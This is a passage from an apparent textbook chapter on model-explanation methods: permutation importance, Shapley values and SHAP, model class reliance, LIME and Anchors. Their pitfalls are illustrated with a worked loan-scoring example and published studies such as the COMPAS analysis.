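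### Impossible applicants

The loan inputs are independent, so every shuffled applicant could exist. Real inputs are usually correlated, and shuffling one of them then produces cases that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy to measure its importance means the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

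The two credit bureaus from earlier, which always report the same utilisation, make the problem easy to calculate. For applicants with clean records the score is 0.1 + 0.2u, and a lender could write the last term in several ways:

| Utilisation term | Permutation importance of u₁ | Permutation importance of u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2u₁ | 0.0067 | 0 |
| 0.1u₁ + 0.1u₂ | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 0.5u₁ − 0.3u₂ | 0.0417 | 0.0150 |

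The three versions give every real applicant the same score. Their scores differ only for records with mismatched utilisation, such as 0.9 at one bureau and 0.1 at the other. Shuffling creates such records, and the importance of u₁ varies by a factor of 25 depending on how the formula scores them.

A flexible model can make an irrelevant input appear to matter even when the true relationship is simple. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 points in which the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise. The second input, x₂, had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so the points lay close to a diagonal line. They trained a random forest on these points and repeated the experiment 100 times. Near the diagonal, the forest's predictions correctly depended only on x₁. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from points at one end of the diagonal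 or the other. Some trees used points with a similar x₁ and others used points with a similar x₂, so the forest's predictions there depended on both inputs. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into those corners, where x₂ appears to matter.

In a larger simulation with ten inputs, Hooker and Mentch gave x₁ to x₅ equal effects and made only x₁ and x₂ correlated. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three, and often above an input with a larger effect. Linear regression kept the correct order, because a straight line keeps the same slope in regions with no data. The distortion therefore needs both correlated inputs and a flexible model, but that combination is common. On real data about hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they only shuffled its values and low when they also retrained the forest afterward.

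Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in a linear regression with pairwise interactions that predicted Boston house prices. The share of land zoned for large plots had a permutation importance of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Restricting the shuffling to realistic combinations reduced the importance to 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so the size of the problem depends on how a model behaves where it has no data.

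### Shuffling within similar cases

Conditional permutation importance avoids impossible combinations of inputs by exchanging a variable's values only between cases that agree on the other inputs. In Fisher and colleagues' example, a model predicts promotions from age and wealth. Exchanging wealth values only between people of the same age shows how much the model relies on information in wealth that age doesn't already provide.

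Exact matches are rare when there are many inputs or when they are continuous. One alternative is to predict the input from all the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. If someone has a predicted wealth of 50 and an actual wealth of 60, the error is 10, and adding it to another person's predicted wealth of 200 gives 210. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still create values outside the possible range, so they first convert each input to a score on the normal curve, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes how the inputs are related.

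*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that conditional shuffling and retraining aim to estimate the same quantity, and warns that conditional importance can be far too low for highly correlated inputs. In the ten-input simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the conditional importance of x₁ drops from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9, although its effect on the outcome stays the same. In the example with two credit bureaus, each bureau's utilisation figure has a conditional importance of zero because the lender can always get it from the other bureau, so an analyst who dropped every input with zero importance would lose utilisation altogether.

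Whether that counts as an underestimate depends on the purpose. The two zeros are correct for a lender choosing which bureau to stop paying, provided it keeps one of the two bureaus.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among people who contribute more in some combinations than in others. To apply it to a prediction, researchers treat the inputs as the contributors. They define v(S) as the model's average prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input j is

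φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where p is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. The second bracket is what j adds to the inputs already in S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that j adds when the inputs become known one at a time in random order.

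For applicant A, with u = 1 and m = 1, there are four sets to consider:

| Known about A | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 |
| Utilisation | 0.60 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If utilisation comes first, it adds 0.25 and the missed payment then adds 0.30. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 0.15 and utilisation then adds 0.40. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.325 for utilisation and 0.225 for the missed payment. These add up to 0.55, which is A's score of 0.9 minus the average score of 0.35.

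Missed payments had the higher permutation importance, but utilisation accounts for more of applicant A's score. The order reverses because permutation importance averages over all applicants, while these Shapley values describe only A, whose utilisation is at its maximum. For applicant B, whose utilisation of 0.6 is close to average, the Shapley values are 0.065 for utilisation and 0.165 for the missed payment.

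Shapley values don't show the interaction either. The additive model −0.2 + 0.65u + 0.45m has the same average as the loan formula, gives A the same score and has the same Shapley values for A. Yet a missed payment adds 0.45 for everybody in that model, whereas in the loan formula it adds nothing for someone with no card debt. Permutation importance also misses the interaction, since a calibrated additive model with slopes of about 0.58 and 0.35 would have the same importances of 0.057 and 0.060.

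Shapley's formula can also apply to a whole model if v(S) is the reduction in error that the inputs in S make possible. This measure, known as SAGE, gives 0.0246 for utilisation and 0.0263 for missed payments. Each figure is the reduction from that input alone plus half of the 0.0075 that comes from the interaction, so they add up to the total reduction of 0.0508.

### The fairness axioms and what they leave open

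Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Symmetry requires two inputs to get the same share if they add the same amount to every set. The dummy axiom requires an input that never adds anything to get zero. Linearity requires that when two problems are added together, each input's shares are added too.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these ideas together as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They replace the axioms with three of their own. The attributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every set. Shapley values are again the only solution. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) emphasises, the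 proof takes v as given. The axioms don't determine what it means for an input to be unknown, and the definition chosen can change the ranking.

One part of the choice is the starting point. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), people usually compare a prediction either with the model's average output or with its output for a chosen baseline case. If the lender compares B with somebody who has a clean record and no card debt, and uses that person's values for unknown inputs, utilisation gets 0.30 and the missed payment 0.18. When B was compared with the average applicant, the missed payment mattered more than twice as much as utilisation. Both pairs of values satisfy every axiom, even though they rank the two inputs differently.

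The other part is how to fill in the unknown inputs when they are correlated with the known ones. The marginal version draws them from the whole population, ignoring what is known. The conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. The two agree for the loan model because its inputs are independent, but they differ if the data also include the warning letter that the lender posts after every missed payment. The formula doesn't use the letter, so the marginal version gives it zero and leaves A's other values unchanged. In the conditional version, someone who knows about the letter also knows about the missed payment, so the two share the credit:

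| Shapley values for A | Utilisation | Missed payment | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

An auditor checking whether the formula uses a forbidden input needs the marginal version, since the conditional one can't distinguish an input the formula uses from one that is only correlated with it. But the marginal version, like shuffling, can combine known and unknown values into impossible cases. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues looked at a house with a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, in thousands of dollars. Its marginal Shapley value for property tax was 448. The calculation had averaged over imaginary versions of the house, including one for which the regression predicted a value of about −1,000.

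### How SHAP avoids counting every set

A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible sets of inputs, so calculating Shapley values directly is rarely possible. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast for every model.

Kernel SHAP, the version that works for any model, turns the problem into a regression. It samples some sets of inputs and estimates v for each by filling in the missing inputs from background data. It then fits an additive model to these estimates, giving a set of size s the weight

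(p − 1) / [C(p, s) × s × (p − s)]

where C(p, s) is the number of sets of that size. The additive model has to match the prediction exactly when all inputs are known and the average when none are. With these weights, the fitted contributions are the Shapley values if the regression includes every set, and approximations if it includes only a sample.

For A, the two contributions must add up to 0.55 and be as close as possible to what each input adds by itself, 0.25 and 0.15. Those figures add up to 0.40, so the regression divides the remaining 0.15 equally and gets 0.325 and 0.225 again.

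Lundberg and Lee's approximation assumes that the inputs are independent, which makes it a marginal method. A later method, Tree SHAP, uses the branches of decision trees to avoid going through the sets one by one, and is much faster for boosted trees and random forests. Both methods still require the analyst to choose v, and with an unsuitable v, even a fast, exact calculation can measure something other than what the analyst wants to know.

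### Objections to Shapley values

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley's formula has mathematical properties people may not want in an explanation, and that the resulting values do poorly at providing what people expect from one. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the values have a clear meaning.

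The efficiency axiom illustrates the objection, because it requires the shares to add up even when part of the score belongs to no single input. A's score is 0.55 above the average, and 0.15 of that arises only because A has both a high utilisation and a missed payment. The Shapley values give half of this 0.15 to each input, and someone who sees only the totals, 0.325 and 0.225, can't recover it. An additive model with independent inputs has no joint effect to split, so the objection is weak there, but people rarely need SHAP for such a model.

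In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call an input relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one irreducible explanation, meaning a set of input values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed. They show that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant input and non-zero for an irrelevant one, and can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that, for any number of inputs, some yes-or-no functions produce such misrankings.

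Two of these faults appear in the loan model. An applicant with a missed payment and no card debt scores 0.1, and would score the same without the missed payment. Utilisation alone therefore guarantees the score, and the missed payment is irrelevant to it. Yet the missed payment has a Shapley value of 0.075, because it raises the average prediction when utilisation is unknown.

The lender refuses an applicant with a missed payment and a utilisation of exactly 0.5, but would have approved the loan if utilisation had been slightly lower. Yet the Shapley value of utilisation is zero, because learning it does not change the average prediction, which stays at 0.35 if utilisation comes first and at 0.5 if it comes second.

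A defender could reply that the Shapley value compares this person with the average applicant, whose utilisation is also 0.5, so utilisation can't explain the difference. Explaining the decision instead of the score removes only one of the two faults. If v(S) is the chance of refusal, both inputs get 0.375, but for the person without card debt, the irrelevant missed payment still gets 0.125.

Huang and Marques-Silva trace the trouble to counting every set of inputs. Shapley's original problem did this, but they argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that a calculation of importance shouldn't. They show that misleading values exist, but not how often they occur in practice. The loan example suggests that they can occur even with ordinary functions. Anyone who uses SHAP to tell an applicant what to change should take seriously both this objection and the theorems on attribution methods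 in a later section.

Another complaint is that Shapley values give importance to inputs that don't affect the outcome. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two inputs, which had a correlation of 0.6 with each other. SAGE gave the other input a positive importance. The exact formula gives it 18 per cent of the total, because it predicts 36 per cent of the variation when added first and nothing more when added second. A scientist looking for the inputs that affect an outcome would count this as a false discovery.

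Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, answer that giving a stand-in some of the shared credit is not an error if the purpose is to divide predictive information among overlapping measurements, because the stand-in does carry some of that information. Their argument supports using Shapley values to measure predictive information, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which inputs a formula used.

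### Importance across all good models

Every measure so far depends on one model or one training algorithm. Another equally accurate model might rely on different inputs, as the credit bureau example showed. Fisher and colleagues therefore look at the whole Rashomon set, the models of a given class that predict almost as well as a reference model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set:

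[min MR(f), max MR(f)] over all f in the Rashomon set

If the upper end is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the input. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model relies on it. In the loan example, the additive model −0.05 + 0.5u + 0.3m has an error 4 per cent higher than the formula's, so a tolerance of 10 per cent would include both. The additive model's reliance on utilisation is 1.23 and the formula's is 1.32, so the range must include at least these two values.

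Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS without access to its secret formula. They had the records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, and used 500 to train models to imitate COMPAS's score for violent reoffending and the rest for measurement. They included every model in their class whose error was within about 10 per cent of the reference model's. They then shuffled race and sex together, and separately shuffled age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony.

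| Inputs shuffled together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good imitations of COMPAS don't use race or sex, and for the others, shuffling these inputs raises the error by at most 56 per cent. All good imitations depend substantially on age, prior offences and the type of charge. This conclusion is more careful than the one ProPublica drew from a single linear approximation, because it accounts for other models that fit equally well.

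The conclusion about COMPAS itself also assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does, whether COMPAS uses them directly or through unmeasured stand-ins. Outsiders can't check this assumption. The division of the inputs is also debatable. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions can partly stand in for race where the police arrest some groups more readily than others, so a low reliance on race doesn't show that the score treats groups fairly.

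The range also depends on the class of models. With the two bureaus, each applicant's score a·u₁ + (0.2 − a)·u₂ is the same for every value of a, so reliance on u₁ has no upper limit unless the class limits the size of the weights. The class in the COMPAS study had such a limit, which determined the upper end of 3.61; the accuracy requirement did not. Finding the range is also a hard search problem. Fisher and colleagues solve it for linear models and some flexible extensions of them, but describe it as an open problem for neural networks.

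Their conditional version works the same way but shuffles values only among similar cases, and it generally gives a range closer to 1. Dong and Rudin have since worked on ways to visualise a whole Rashomon set, so that analysts can see more than its two extremes.

### Choosing a measure

Recent work has moved away from looking for one best measure. Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend first defining the theoretical quantity, then choosing how to estimate it, and finally quantifying the estimate's uncertainty. They propose a single minimum requirement: an input should have zero importance exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. Conditional permutation and retraining meet this requirement, but Shapley values don't.

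This requirement suits scientists who want to select inputs, but it does not suit every aim. It would give both credit bureaus zero importance, a case that Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others. They accept that different aims call for different treatment of overlap. For example, floor area and the number of rooms carry much of the same information about house prices. Discounting both makes sense for someone interested in unique contributions, but not for someone interested in useful predictors.

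Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the measures disagree sharply. The outcome is Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent and vary around zero. A third input, Q, is an imperfect copy of Z and has no effect of its own. If the correlation between Q and Z is 0.9, their definitions give these values:

| Input | Alone | Beyond the others | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
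| W | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

None of the three inputs, W, Z and Q, predicts the outcome alone, because a high Z raises the outcome when W is positive and lowers it when W is negative. Screening inputs one at a time would therefore discard all three. Z adds little beyond the others because Q can nearly replace it. Q gets some Shapley credit because it helps predict the outcome when W is known and Z is not.

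Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend different measures for different decisions. Importance alone suits someone who wants to screen inputs, judge a cheap measurement that would be used by itself, or find a substitute when the full data are unavailable. Importance beyond the others (leave-one-out importance) suits someone deciding whether to pay for an additional measurement. Shapley values suit an analyst who has to divide credit among several correlated measurements of the same thing. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), which examines which patient characteristics predict how much a treatment helps, finds the same blind spots. Importance alone is close to zero for a characteristic that works only through interactions, and leave-one-out importance is close to zero for one that has a near copy.

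All these recommendations concern the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. An auditor investigating one lender's formula needs to know how that formula uses its inputs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stress that an attribution can describe a trained model correctly and still misstate how much an input helps to predict the outcome in the population, since the model may have learned the relationship badly. Model reliance or marginal Shapley values suit the auditor better, together with a check on how many impossible cases went into the calculation.

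### Importance is not causation

An input can be important to a model without causing the outcome. A measure of importance would have correctly shown that the pneumonia model relied on asthma, but a reader might have concluded that asthma protects patients. A more accurate measure wouldn't prevent this mistake, which comes from treating a fact about the model as a fact about medicine.

Fisher and colleagues work out when the two coincide. Let T be a treatment that some people receive and others don't, and suppose the model gives the true average outcome for every combination of inputs. Two further conditions are necessary. Among people with the same other inputs, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it, and everyone must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Model reliance on T then equals

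1 + [variance of T / unexplained variance of the outcome] × Σ [(average effect)² + variance of the effect]

where the sum has one term for treated people and one for untreated people.

Suppose, unrealistically, that missed payments met these conditions in the loan example. The variance of m is 0.25 and the unexplained variance is 0.177. A missed payment raises the chance of default by 0.6u, which has mean 0.3 and variance 0.03. The formula gives 1 + (0.25/0.177) × 2 × (0.09 + 0.03) = 1.34, the same as the direct calculation.

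Even under these ideal conditions, importance differs from effect size. Squaring removes the sign, so a harmful treatment and a helpful one can have the same importance. A treatment that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero but can still be important. Importance also depends on how common the treatment is. If only one applicant in ten had missed a payment, the permutation importance of missed payments would fall from 0.060 to 0.022, even though a missed payment would harm each applicant who had one just as much.

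Applicants can make a similar mistake when they treat importance as advice. Judging by B's Shapley values, the missed payment is the main problem, but B can't undo it. Cutting utilisation to just under 0.5 would get B the loan, even though utilisation has a Shapley value of only 0.065. But this is only an effect on the lender's score. Whether moving the debt elsewhere would make B less likely to default depends on B's finances and can't be calculated from the formula.

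## Local surrogate models

B wants to know how the score would respond to changes in B's own case. Importance measures don't show this, but local surrogates are meant to. A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that approximates a complicated model near a single input. People read its coefficients as a description of the complicated model there. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model an analyst can query, because it needs only the model's outputs.

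### How LIME works

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the case.
2. Get the model's prediction for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to these predictions, so that close copies count most.
5. Report the coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

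Here f is the black box, x is the case, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is a readable version of it, and D is a distance. The kernel width σ determines how large the neighbourhood is. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. The penalty Ω is infinite for any surrogate with more than K coefficients, which makes K a hard limit. Finding the best K inputs exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. (Kernel SHAP solves a similar regression with different weights.)

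The readable version z′ makes the method usable for text and images. A text classifier may convert words into hundreds of numbers that people can't interpret, but LIME treats a text as a set of words that are either present or absent. It makes each copy by randomly choosing how many words to keep, then which ones. For an image, an algorithm first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and LIME greys out a random selection of the patches. The surrogate has one coefficient per word or patch.

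This choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model responds to the colour of the whole picture, so greying out patches can't show why the picture gets that label.

They also tested LIME on classifiers for which they already knew which words determined each prediction. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to classify reviews of books and DVDs, using no more than ten words for any one review. On average, LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words. In another example, LIME helped expose a flaw in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99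 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned from the message headers, which would not help it classify text from other sources.

### The husky and the wolf

In the experiment that made LIME famous, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

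They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions after seeing the patches LIME highlighted in the same photographs.

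| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group that simply looked at the photographs a second time. The flaw was also very easy to see, since it occupied whole patches of the picture. Because every student saw a bad classifier, the experiment can't show whether LIME would have made them distrust a good one.

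### The loan model in different neighbourhoods

Suppose an analyst who doesn't know the loan formula applies LIME to applicant A, who has u = 1 and m = 1. The samples spread utilisation evenly between 0 and 1, and half of them have a missed payment. The surrogate is a + bu + cm, which has no interaction term, so it needs a single slope for utilisation. The true slope is 0.8 for samples with a missed payment and 0.2 for the rest, and the regression averages the two:

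b = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

where p is the weighted share of samples with a missed payment. In the same way, c is 0.6 times the weighted average utilisation. A clean record adds 1 to a sample's squared distance from A, which multiplies its weight by exp(−1/σ²), so p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

| Kernel width σ | Weighted share with a missed payment | Slope for utilisation | Coefficient of missed payment | Variation explained (R²) |
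|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| All samples weigh the same | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The correct slope for A is 0.8. A surrogate fitted over a wide neighbourhood gives 0.5, which is wrong for every applicant, because each applicant's slope is either 0.2 or 0.8. The R² of 0.85 does little to reveal this error.

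No kernel width works well for both inputs. A narrower kernel gives A a better slope, and the coefficient for A's missed payment approaches its true effect of 0.6 only as the kernel narrows further. But at σ = 0.2, switching to a clean record multiplies a sample's weight by exp(−25), or about one 70-billionth. Nearly all the weight is then on samples with a missed payment, and the regression has almost nothing to compare them with.

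### What theory shows about the kernel width

The loan model has an interaction, and one might hope that LIME at least behaves well for models without one. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what it returns for a linear model. They analysed the version of LIME for tables, which first divides each input into bins, normally four, that each hold the same share of the data. The surrogate then uses yes-or-no inputs such as "utilisation is in the same bin as this applicant's". If the true slope of input j is aⱼ, then with many samples its coefficient approaches

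−aⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the applicant's bin, and θⱼ depends on where the edges of the bin lie relative to the centre of the weighted samples. The whole expression equals aⱼ times the difference between the input's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside.

The coefficient is proportional to the true slope, and an input that the model ignores gets zero. But the difference between the two averages depends on the kernel width and can also be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other inputs that had no effect. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two inputs matter equally. At a width of 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation. According to the formula, its coefficient would have the wrong sign at any smaller width.

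That analysis measured distance slightly differently from the published software. In the software, a sample's weight depends on how many of its bins differ from the applicant's, as Garreau and von Luxburg describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). The default width is √(0.75d) for d inputs, so a sample that differs in every bin has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that matches in every bin. The "local" explanation is therefore nearly global by default.

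Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless consider the default satisfactory and recommend large widths, because all coefficients shrink to zero at very small widths. With this weighting, the width no longer affects the coefficients of a linear model, but for a non-linear model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as they varied the width. Their advice avoids the worst artefacts but gives up much of the locality that LIME was chosen for. In the loan example, it leads towards the bottom row of the table.

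Everyone in the same bins gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. A would get the same explanation as somebody who has missed a payment and has a utilisation of 0.76, although their scores are 0.90 and 0.71. The explanation also depends on the number of bins. With four bins and equal weights, B's utilisation of 0.6 has a coefficient of 0.08. With five, it falls into the middle bin, from 0.4 to 0.6. The average utilisation is 0.5 both in that bin and across the other four, so the coefficient is zero at any kernel width, and the explanation doesn't show B that cutting utilisation would secure the loan. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients of a linear model close to zero.

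### Different runs, different explanations

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same case can rank the inputs differently. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time, but it doesn't make that explanation more accurate.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, but their proof requires many more samples when there are more inputs or the kernel is narrower. Images are difficult because they can have hundreds of patches as inputs.

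In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on a neural network that classifies these pages and calculated the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if all runs rank the regions in the same order. They compared two common superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with boxes around the printed text and with a plain grid. They also calculated R² and an insertion score, which is high if the network's confidence rises quickly as one restores regions to a blank page in LIME's order of importance.

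| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² of the surrogate | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that the regions should match a document's structure. Text boxes did best on the insertion score, and they showed that the network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, which superpixels often obscured. But the most stable explanations came from the 4 × 4 grid, whose squares don't follow the layout. When Telnoff and colleagues combined text boxes with finer and finer grids, agreement between runs fell from 0.88 to 0.62. The number of regions therefore probably explains much of the difference in stability, since a regression with 16 coefficients needs far fewer samples than one with hundreds.

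Stability can also vary from case to case. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to energy systems. The explanations of detected faults hardly changed between runs. Explanations of predicted energy use varied more for cases near the boundary between two types of building.

### Samples that could not exist

Like permutation importance, LIME for tables varies each input independently, so it can create impossible cases, such as applicants who received the lender's warning letter without missing a payment. A flexible model could respond to such applicants in any way, and those responses would affect LIME's coefficients. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists ignoring the dependence between inputs among LIME's main weaknesses, and finds that LIME has trouble detecting which inputs matter locally when a model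 follows different rules in different regions.

Perturbing images and text can also produce inputs unlike the training data. An invoice with half its regions blacked out hardly resembles the pages a classifier learned from, and a review with random words missing is seldom grammatical. When Ribeiro and colleagues later pasted parts of a beagle onto unrelated pictures, the network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90 per cent confidence for some very strange images, including dogs underwater and a dog with a human body. These responses show how the network behaves on such images, but they may have little to do with how it classifies ordinary photographs.

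### Poor fit that users never see

A surrogate can be stable and still imitate the model poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a model may be too nonlinear, even near one case, for any linear surrogate to be faithful. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the user the result. Yet in *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin object that users can't tell from a LIME explanation how faithful it is or where it applies. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that even for a linear model, the surrogate's error at the explained case generally doesn't shrink to zero, however many samples LIME takes.

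Telnoff and colleagues found that the surrogate explained 22 per cent of the variation in the network's output across the samples with SLIC, and still only 56 per cent with text boxes. Someone who saw only the coefficients or the highlighted regions could not detect this difference in fit.

Reporting R² with every explanation would take little effort and would expose the worst cases, but users would also need the kernel width, and preferably the coefficients at several widths. R² measures agreement only over the neighbourhood the analyst chose, and in the loan example a surrogate with an R² of 0.85 has a slope that is wrong for everyone. If A's slope moves from 0.50 to 0.79 as the kernel narrows, the analyst knows that the model is curved or that its inputs interact.

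### Repairs

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, sorts the problems into locality, fidelity and stability, and notes that someone faced with an unstable explanation can't tell which part of the procedure caused it. Most variants change one part. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list more than a dozen, with the drawbacks of each. These are typical:

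| Variant | What it changes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| DLIME | Replaces random sampling with a fixed procedure based on clusters in the data | May miss subtle patterns |
| MeLIME | Draws samples that resemble the data | Requires knowledge of the field |
| OptiLIME | Searches for a kernel width that balances fit and stability | Needs a lot of computation |
| BayLIME | Starts the regression from prior beliefs about the coefficients | Wrong beliefs bias the result |
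| LORE | Uses a decision tree as the surrogate | Needs a genetic algorithm to generate the neighbourhood |

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace the linear surrogate with a neural version of a decision tree, whose splits are gradual instead of abrupt. They report that it matches the black box more closely than the usual surrogates on several benchmark tables, but needs more computation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports a similar gain for a variant called HF-LIME, whose errors were smaller and less variable than LIME's for every dataset and classifier tested. In both cases, the method's designers ran the comparison and scored the surrogates on agreement with the black box, which should favor more flexible surrogates.

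More flexibility makes the surrogate harder to read. In the loan example, adding the product term um to the surrogate would recover the formula exactly at any kernel width that leaves enough samples to fit. An analyst with two inputs might think of adding that term, but one with 50 inputs would have 1,225 pairs to consider, and a surrogate that included them all would itself need explaining.

### Anchors

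Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues' own alternative, describes the neighbourhood of a case with an if-then rule instead of a set of slopes, so the user can see exactly where the explanation applies. For a review containing "This movie is not bad", the rule might be "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the model predicts a positive review".

A rule A that fits the case x is an anchor if

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A) ≥ τ

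where z is a random altered copy of the case. The left-hand side is the rule's precision, and τ is the threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The algorithm can only estimate the precision from samples, so it requires 95 per cent confidence that the true value reaches the threshold. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most promising candidates and spends most of its queries on those that are hard to tell apart. Among the rules that qualify, it prefers the one with the greatest coverage, which here means the share of sampled cases that meet the rule.

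For B's refusal, "missed payment" alone has a precision of 0.5, because the lender approves half of the people with a missed payment. Adding "utilisation of at least 0.5" raises the precision to 1, with a coverage of 25 per cent. But a precision threshold of 0.95 also allows a looser rule. Of the people with a missed payment and a utilisation of at least 0.475, the lender refuses 0.5/0.525, or 95.2 per cent. This rule covers slightly more people, so the algorithm would choose it if both cut-offs were available. Yet somebody with a missed payment and a utilisation of 0.48 meets the rule and gets the loan, so an anchor is only approximately a sufficient explanation. The 95 per cent is also a share of the sampled cases, so it may not hold for real applicants, and it does not measure whether the model's predictions are correct.

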